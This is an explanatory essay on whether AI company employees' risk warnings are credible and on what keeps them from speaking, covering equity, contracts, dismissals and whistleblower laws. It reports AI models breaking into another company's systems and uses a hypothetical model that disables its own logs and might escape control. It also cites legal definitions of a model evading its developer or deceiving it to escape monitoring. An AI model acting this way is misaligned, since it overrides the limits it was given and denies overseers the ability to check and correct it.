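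In an April 2023 follow-up, the Existential Risk Observatory also asked 350 Americans whether they trusted the outlet whose item they had seen. An item from *The Economist* raised awareness of the risk in 52% of those who saw it, and items from Fox News in around 30%. More than 80% had some trust in *The Economist*, compared with about 58% for Fox. But only 50 people saw each item, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points between two items. The items also differed in content and length. A commenter on the first study pointed out that people on the platform the Observatory recruited from are unusually liberal and educated, which by itself might favour *The Economist* over Fox.

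Tone affects credibility too. Johanna, who posted the results of an Oxford master's dissertation, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated the danger extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. But they also found the article less credible, which offset part of the effect. Because the study used only one article for each tone, some other difference between the texts may explain the results. Still, an insider's warning may be less credible if it is made as alarming as possible.

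Extinction may be a hard subject for any messenger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. They argue that years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Their test came before the hacking incidents and slowdown calls of 2026, and the Engagious groups suggest that a concrete example can partly overcome the difficulty of relating to such a danger.

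People outside the companies can also persuade newcomers to the topic, at least face to face. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Among 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, so these results are weak evidence about the general public.

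Some campaigners have turned to popular personalities instead of experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes AI safety groups sponsoring social media posts and working with influencers such as the author and YouTuber Hank Green. One eight-week fellowship required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. This approach relies on trust the creators have already earned, but viewers who learn about the funding may discount their warnings as they would an executive's.

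No published experiment seems to have compared employees, former employees and executives directly as messengers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute published, comes closest. It asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, but it put "AI company executives and engineers" into a single category, so it doesn't measure trust in engineers who publicly disagree with their chief executive or who have resigned. University researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted sources. One person in five trusted nobody. Company executives and engineers were trusted as much as university researchers only among people who knew least about what AI can do.

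In the missing experiment, which would be simple to run, researchers would show everyone the same warning and randomly attribute it to a chief executive, a current employee, a former employee who gave up shares, a professor, or nobody. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked American voters about quotations from Sam Altman, Pope Leo XIV and others with the names removed. Restoring the names for a random half of the sample would have shown how much each name changed the responses. An experiment would need about 1,600 people for each version to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. Researchers should also ask participants separately whether the speaker is sincere and whether the speaker is right.

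### Marketing, capture and carrying on

Some critics think AI companies' warnings are marketing. Saying that a technology could end the world makes it sound extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors and recruits. The warnings have worked badly as advertising to the public, since only 11% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample thought AI was having a positive impact. But investors may react differently, and the criticism is plausible for vague statements about how powerful future systems will be.

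A commercial motive explains admissions of failure less well. OpenAI's reputation had little to gain from revealing that its own models had broken into another company. The case is still mixed, because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, and OpenAI's announcement spoke of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. A listener might reasonably give the admission a likelihood ratio between 1.25 and 10. Even when a company has a commercial reason to exaggerate a danger, the danger can be real.

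Some critics say the warnings are meant to bring about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that should restrain them to their own advantage, for instance by backing requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in a public post of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

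AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction drew politicians away from proven harms and towards weak rules. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated a statement by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, by AlgorithmWatch's account, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence gives the argument some support, but she may have had other reasons to favour weaker rules, such as wanting Europe to have more AI companies of its own.

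Sacks fears that the warnings will produce too much regulation, while AlgorithmWatch fears they will produce too little. Each could be right about a different law, so it makes more sense to judge the proposal than the motive. A costly licence for every developer would protect the largest companies, whereas a safety test for only the most powerful models would mainly burden the companies asking for it. It also matters who sets the standard. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Sacks's own interests deserve the same scrutiny. Toscano and Stone describe him as a billionaire AI investor, and in the quotation they tested, he calls for "a lot of red tape" to go.

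A simpler objection is that people who believed their own warnings would stop building AI. Continuing to build it is some evidence of insincerity. If 95% of insincere staff and 60% of sincere staff would stay, then learning that someone has stayed lowers the probability that they are sincere from 50% to 39%. Staying is weaker evidence if more sincere people would stay, perhaps because they expect a less careful person to replace them. They could still be deceiving themselves, since it is easy to sincerely hold a belief that lets you keep a well-paid job.

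The objection also does not apply to insiders who leave. Lange reports that in September 2026 a researcher publicly quit Anthropic over concerns that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, echoed the warning and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. Anyone who discounts Hubinger's warning because he works at Anthropic should give more weight to the researcher who left, who warned of the same thing.

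## What keeps employees from speaking?

An employee who wants to say that her company skipped a particular safety test has probably promised to keep such things confidential, and she may lose her job and a large part of her pay. She may also wonder whether she has misunderstood the test. A general warning is easier to give. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, and Evan Hubinger, who echoed his warning and stayed, could say that AI might kill everyone without revealing a secret.

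### Contracts

A confidentiality agreement forbids staff from revealing non-public information, such as test results or a model's design, and usually still applies after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even using public facts. An employee bound only by confidentiality can still call her employer reckless, but she can't reveal confidential evidence to support the claim.

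Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees for a non-disparagement promise and threatened to cancel their vested equity if they refused. Vested equity is pay in shares or share-like rights that an employee has already earned, usually by staying for a set time. According to the Vox report that Futurism quotes, the agreement banned criticism for life, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the threat to equity back to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Because the agreement was secret, a journalist who heard no complaints from former staff could not tell whether they were satisfied or had signed it.

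Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He wrote online that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. If both figures are right, he expected his refusal to leave the family with about $350,000 at most.

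Vox published its investigation on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the threat. His statement appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI told former employees that their equity was safe whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his, according to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. He could not have known he would keep it when he refused to sign, so his refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere.

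OpenAI also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it, except where the company had made a matching promise not to criticise them. AIWI counts only five people who have publicly confirmed their release, though others may have been released without saying so publicly. Anthropic had put similar terms in its severance agreements, which offer departing staff extra money. One of its co-founders said in July 2024 that the company had begun removing these terms and would not enforce them in existing agreements.

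Confidentiality still binds both current and former staff. Kokotajlo said he remained under the obligations he had accepted when he joined. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that when he and other insiders took their concerns to the *New York Times* in June 2024, his only specific complaint in the article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. That is plausible, but an outsider cannot rule out that the critics had few specific failures to report.

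Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that a contract can deter people even if a court would refuse to enforce it, because being sued is expensive and frightening. If a former employee thinks there is a one in ten chance that speaking will cost her $2 million, her expected loss is $200,000 before legal fees. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's promise left other AI companies free to propose equally broad terms. AIWI reports that in January 2026 the Future of Life Institute scored companies on whether they had made clear that their agreements do not restrict safety whistleblowing. Anthropic got ten out of ten, OpenAI and Google seven, and Meta and xAI zero. A zero means that a company has published no such assurance, and its contracts may or may not contain a gag clause.

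### Shares

An employee who leaves OpenAI or Anthropic today can expect to keep her vested equity, but she loses the rest. Suppose an engineer receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after one year and the share price has not changed, she keeps $1 million and gives up $3 million. If the price has risen fivefold, she keeps $5 million and gives up $15 million.

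A rising share price makes it more expensive for an employee to leave, but it also gives her enough money to live without the job. An employee who earned most of her shares years ago may mainly feel freer to leave, whereas a recent recruit still has most of her equity to lose. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

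Employees' equity has become very valuable. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its employees' options and shares were worth close to $250 billion at the offer price, according to Cameron (2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Fore (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*) put the average stake at over $40 million, but a few hundred early employees with more than $100 million each pull that average up. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of roughly 5,300 employees held more than $10 million, so a typical stake is probably much nearer $10 million than $40 million.

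Most of this wealth is still on paper. After a listing, a lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling their shares for a time. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic let current and former staff, and officers and directors other than the founders, sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. That is about 11% of the 2.9 billion options and shares that employees held. More can be sold in stages from 15 December and over the following year. Until they can sell, even former employees have a reason to want a high share price.

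Coxon's resignation post drew more than 115 million views, yet ten weeks later Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion. This suggests that a general warning does little damage to the share price and colleagues' savings, although proof that the company had hidden a failed safety test might do much more damage.

OpenAI has not yet gone public, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported in September that its plans to do so had slipped towards 2027. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only in sales that the company arranges. If the company decides who may take part in those sales, it has some power over current and former employees who criticise it, even if it never uses that power.

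Some people speak anyway. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after a listing and lock-up. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how, the morning after he left, he posted that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell if they could. He did this although the shares were a large part of his wealth and he was starting a business to sell training data to the same companies. But calling a company overpriced is a milder accusation than calling it dangerous.

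### Dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in the spring of 2024 shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish retaliation. He worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 2023 he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign actors "egregiously insufficient". After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members. Human resources gave him an official warning for doing so.

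The following spring, by his account, a company lawyer asked him about his views on AGI and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI then fired him, saying he had leaked information. The alleged leak was a document about safety and security planning that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing a detail he considered sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He says OpenAI told him the earlier warning over the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

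OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. The report also supports his view that the security problem was real. In early 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum, and executives told the staff but not the public or the FBI.

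None of this shows why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. He says that employees often shared safety ideas with outside researchers, so the best evidence would be how OpenAI treated the others who did. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time for alleged leaking. Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team, but two cases are too few to show a pattern. Aschenbrenner also admits that he was not always diplomatic. People who press a concern hard tend to annoy their managers and talk to outsiders, which gives an employer other grounds for firing them.

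Most American employers can dismiss staff at will, for almost any reason the law does not forbid. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress, lists at-will dismissal, intimidation and non-disclosure agreements as barriers for AI whistleblowers. Its signatories campaign for stronger protection. They do not say how many AI employees companies have punished, and such a figure would leave out employees who stayed silent out of fear.

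There is better evidence that employees fear punishment for speaking than that companies punish them. Thirteen people signed the Right to Warn letter, a 2024 appeal for freedom to speak about AI risks. According to AIWI, four of the five current employees who signed withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former employees. The numbers are small, but they fit the explanation that current employees were more likely to withhold their names because they could still be fired.

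### The next job

A former employee may still need work from her old employer's rivals. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the AI world is small and that the same few people run the models at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A reputation for disloyalty might therefore keep someone from being hired at several companies.

The careers of known critics suggest that this risk is smaller than it seems, at least for safety researchers. AIWI reports that William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the Right to Warn letter after leaving OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. Neel Nanda, the only current employee who signed by name, still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and another signatory run research organisations, and Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that had reached $1.5 billion when Fortune (2025) profiled him. But people with good prospects risk less by speaking, so their careers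 may be weak evidence of what would happen to an unknown engineer. A safety researcher, unlike someone who works on data centres, can also present a public warning as part of her expertise.

Foreign staff who lose their jobs for speaking out may have to find new ones quickly. An employee on an H-1B visa, a common American work permit for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. She might accept losing her salary but not the risk of moving her family abroad. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI employees keep quiet for this reason. The risk matters most to current staff, and it ends once they have permanent residence.

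### Sounding strange

In 2022 participants in an online forum discussed why machine-learning researchers so rarely talked about the danger of AGI. One recalled the old remark that people struggle to understand an idea when their salary depends on not understanding it. Another thought that pay explained only a small part of the silence. He argued that researchers could discuss AGI far more than they did without coming close to resigning, and that many had other excellent job offers. Before researchers have to choose between conscience and job, they must take the argument seriously, mention it to colleagues and conclude that their own work is part of the problem. He thought most of the field had not got that far.

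He gave three reasons why researchers who did change their minds seldom told their peers. They did not want to sound like weird outsiders. Colleagues might hear the argument as an attack on the field. And scientists have little practice in steering a technology based on its long-term consequences, so the few who wanted to try felt nervous and alone.

A commenter who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory said that raising AGI safety was a faux pas there, even over lunch. It distracted people from the problem they were working on and implied that work they all cared about was harmful. It could also mark the speaker as a member of an online community that colleagues associated with unpopular politics. The commenter concluded that most engineers take their moral priorities from the people around them, so a better argument would achieve little until their peers respected it.

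All of this is personal impression, but some survey results fit it. Most of Field's respondents did not know what instrumental convergence meant, which suggests that many had not yet weighed their jobs against the danger. In Karanam's survey, academics named existential risk no more often than people in industry did. They should have named it more often if company pay were the main thing keeping researchers from seeing the danger.

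But the remark about salaries exposes a weakness in the argument. Long before an employee thinks of resigning, her pay can make her reluctant to examine an idea that would make her job hard to justify. She would feel no fear and would sincerely say that the idea had never seemed very interesting. Another participant found the existing arguments for AGI risk not very strong, and thought they were widely accepted in such discussions mostly because people who already believed them were more eager to take part. If he was right, some researchers may be quiet because the arguments don't persuade them.

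Social barriers can keep a whole group quiet even if everyone in it is worried. In a group of ten worried researchers, one might speak only after somebody else has, another only after two people have, and so on up to the last, who waits for ten. Nobody begins, and each may take the others' silence as a sign that they see no danger. If the chief executive then gives a warning, the first researcher speaks, then the second, and so on until all ten have spoken.

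Executives' warnings may have made it easier for employees to speak in 2026. Hubinger backed Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another team at the company, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". An Anthropic employee who says that AI could cause extinction no longer risks sounding like an outsider. Another possible cause is that the models had become much more capable and had broken into real companies. Attitudes may have changed less at other companies. Coxon thought that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

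Loyalty is harder to overcome, because a chief executive who warns about AI in general has not given employees permission to criticise the company. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff signed a letter calling for his return. Aschenbrenner says he felt pressure to sign and was one of the few who refused. Competition can strengthen loyalty by making a company's success seem necessary for safety. Coxon told Axios that at Anthropic there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead. An employee who believes her company is the most careful may keep quiet about its failures to avoid helping a more reckless rival.

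An employee may also doubt her own judgment. Even Kokotajlo, who was willing to lose most of his family's wealth for the right to criticise OpenAI, wrote at the time that he was not sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". The doubt is often reasonable, since companies restrict who can read what. An engineer who sees that a model failed a safety test may assume that someone with fuller access has already dealt with it. If that person assumes the same of the engineer's manager, the failure may go unreported even though nobody tried to hide it.

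## Which warnings do laws and company policies protect?

Suppose an engineer in California notices that a new AI model sometimes switches off the logs that let people check its work. Her company is about to use the model internally to write software. She thinks it could escape the company's control and attack other companies' computers, but her manager thinks the fault is minor. The company has not broken any law or any of its own rules.

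An insider's warning is called a protected disclosure if the law forbids her company to punish her for it. Most American whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal acts, and building or using a dangerous AI may be legal. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points out that workers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety have their own federal whistleblower laws, but AI workers do not. Forty-four states limit an employer's freedom to fire someone for acting in the public interest, but courts have required whistleblowers to name a specific law that the employer broke.

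The table shows whom the engineer could tell with legal protection under each of five sets of rules, assuming she has good grounds for her fear and the danger is serious enough to qualify.

| Rules | Her manager? | A government authority? | A journalist or the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, if her job is to assess or manage such risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's general whistleblower law, if she has any other job | No | No | No |
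| New York's general whistleblower law, if she worked there | Yes | Yes, usually after trying to tell her employer | No |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company has failed to respond properly | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, if she worked there | Only if she reasonably believes the company is breaching the AI Act or another covered law | Same | Same, and mainly in an emergency or after official channels fail |

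### Using financial law to report AI risks

Because no whistleblower law covered them specifically, some OpenAI employees complained in July 2024 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. An SEC rule forbids anyone to stop a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency, and the employees said OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. Besides the non-disparagement clauses, they objected to terms that required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each.

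The complaint was still unresolved when Wilson and colleagues described it a year later. By their account, it also alleged that OpenAI had misled investors by breaking its public promises about safety. They see a weakness in this approach because a company that promised nothing would have misled nobody, however dangerous its models were. The engineer in the example could use this approach only if her company had told investors something false about the model.

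Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 probably gave its employees more whistleblower protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor or the government. If Anthropic misdescribed a safety test in its filings to investors, an employee who reported it could invoke that law. OpenAI is still private, so its employees may not have this protection.

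### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists is protected even if mistaken.

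The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of one of three kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
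- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The third kind is close to the usual fear about unfriendly AGI, and the engineer could argue that a model that disables its own logs might do this. She would still need reasons to expect damage on the required scale. The law sets a minimum size for the harm but no exact probability. A model with a modest chance of doing $2 billion of damage may therefore fall within the definition. If the expected damage is only $900 million and nobody would be hurt, the model falls outside it, even if the damage is almost certain.

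California's SB 53 protects a whistleblower only if she is a covered employee, defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A safety tester probably qualifies, but an engineer who makes the model cheaper to run probably does not, even if she discovers a safety fault. She would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects only reports of legal violations.

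A covered employee can go to her manager, to a colleague who is also covered and has authority to investigate, to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority, but journalists are not on the list. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the whistleblower monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any who are accused in the report. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to post notices of employees' rights.

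SB 53 also narrows the gap by making some safety failures illegal. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally, and then follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company skips a test that its framework requires, employees in any job can report it as a violation of the law.

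A hypothetical case in Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* shows how much of the gap in protection remains. A company learns that users can trick its new model into planning and carrying out cyberattacks that could cripple infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. It adds weak safeguards, misrepresents its test results and releases the model anyway. Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have any recourse. SB 53 might not protect a report of the danger itself, because the damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold and a person is directing the attacks. The employee would do better to argue that the company had lied about following its own framework.

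### New York's two laws

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027 without whistleblower protections, which the law firm Davis Polk lists among its main differences from California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor first signed the act in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed a section protecting employees, contractors and subcontractors, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the whistleblower section was removed earlier.

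New York's AI law does not mention whistleblowers, but this may matter less than it seems. The state's general whistleblower law already protects private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It covers every job and doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. An engineer who finds such a danger by accident therefore has better legal protection in New York than in California, even though California's AI law has a chapter on whistleblowers.

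### The federal bill

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and co-sponsors from both parties introduced a bill that would create a similar protection nationally. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. People could report to a supervisor, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress, and no contract could waive these rights.

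In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest of the federal proposals. They argue that "substantial and specific danger" is a tested standard, since federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees and courts have not required a catastrophe. But the bill's wording about a company's failure to respond to such a danger is new. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete that wording, because a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate.

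When the engineer first tells her manager about the logs, the company has had no chance to respond, so it is hard to argue that it has failed to respond appropriately. If it then adds a token safeguard, it can argue that it did respond appropriately and that the bill doesn't protect her next report. It helps her that the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the company has failed, but nobody yet knows what a court would consider an appropriate response.

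The bill also leaves out some people who are well placed to notice a danger. An outside evaluator, such as one of METR's staff at Anthropic, typically has a contract with the testing organisation, not the AI company. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would not protect her against the company she reports. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company.

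An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. But AI staff may lose more in shares than in pay. Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year, and her dismissal also costs her $3 million in unvested shares. If the case takes a year, double back pay comes to $600,000. The bill does not mention shares, and Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled. The bill also does not stop an employer from using a foreign worker's visa against her.

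The case could easily take longer than a year. The bill would send complaints to the Labor Department under the same procedure that aviation workers use. Wilson and colleagues report that the department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. But the bill would let the employee take her case to federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days.

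Both SB 53 and the federal bill have rules on proof that favour the employee. She has to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. These rules could matter in a January 2026 case that Sayidali and colleagues describe. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Gitau and colleagues would go further and have courts presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

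The bill has hardly moved. BillTrack50 (2025) lists no action after the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to a Senate committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged that committee's chairman to back the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections their best chance of a vote.

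### Would federal law override the states?

Other members of Congress want to replace state laws on frontier AI with a single national standard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft of the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft includes whistleblower protections and would override state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

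In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending in a House committee. The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft bill would also override state AI laws.

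Whistleblower groups had already rejected such a bargain in the letter to Congress that Transparency International U.S. organised in December 2025. They supported Grassley's bill but refused to accept an override of state safety rules in exchange for it. They argued mainly that employees can report a violation only if there is a law to violate, so cancelling those rules would also reduce what employees can safely report.

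The argument is right about some employees and not others. If Congress passed Grassley's bill and overrode SB 53, an engineer like the one in the example who did not work on safety would gain, because she could report a danger without naming a broken law. A colleague who found that the company had published a misleading account of its risks might lose. Today she can report a violation of SB 53, but Grassley's bill protects reports of violations only of federal law. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, without Grassley's bill, the colleague could lose her protection and the engineer would gain nothing.

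### The European directive

The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. They can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel.

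The directive protects reports of breaches, so it has the same basic gap as most American law. But it also treats acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as breaches, even when they are not strictly unlawful. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale risks to public safety. If a company knows that its model disables logs, failing to act may itself be a breach. The company could reply that the AI Act mainly governs models on the European market and exempts research and development before release, so it may not cover a model that only the company's own staff use.

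The directive differs most from the American laws in how it treats public disclosure. It protects someone who goes to the press after the authorities have failed to act within the deadline, usually three months. She can go to the press immediately if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would probably not deal with the breach or might expose her to retaliation. The directive would do little for an engineer in San Francisco, who would probably have to rely on American law if her company fired her.

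### What companies promise

Companies can protect reports that the law does not. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns later that year. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only leading AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. AIWI runs the Publish Your Policies campaign to get the others to do the same. SB 53 requires large developers to have a reporting channel and to tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't require them to publish the channel's details. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check who reads the reports or whether the channel works.

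Published policies can have gaps too. Wilson and colleagues noted that OpenAI said it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies. They were not sure whether this was a promise not to punish people who made them, and it did not appear to cover disclosures to Congress. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. This safeguard did not cover an engineer's concern that the policy itself was too weak.

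Some employees do not know what protection they have. Wilson and colleagues quote answers from an anonymous survey of AI employees by OAISIS/Third Opinion (now AIWI). One employee knew of no way to blow the whistle to the government and believed that doing so would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels. A third would have preferred a more structured channel but thought that telling journalists anonymously might work best for urgent concerns. American law protects disclosures to journalists least, so people who make them depend on staying anonymous. Wilson and colleagues give no sample size or percentages, so these answers do not show how common such views are.

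### The case against broader protection

A company may fear that a disgruntled employee will take its technical secrets to a rival and call it whistleblowing. Wilson and colleagues reply that people can often describe a danger without revealing a secret. How a company trains its model may be a trade secret, but the finding that the model disables its logs need not be. If an employee needs secret details as evidence, she can give them to the authorities alone. Wilson and colleagues add that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed trade secrets.

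The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. But the immunity applies to reports of a suspected violation of law, so it may not protect an engineer who reports that a legal model is dangerous. Congress could extend the immunity to reports of serious danger without allowing anyone to publish the secrets.

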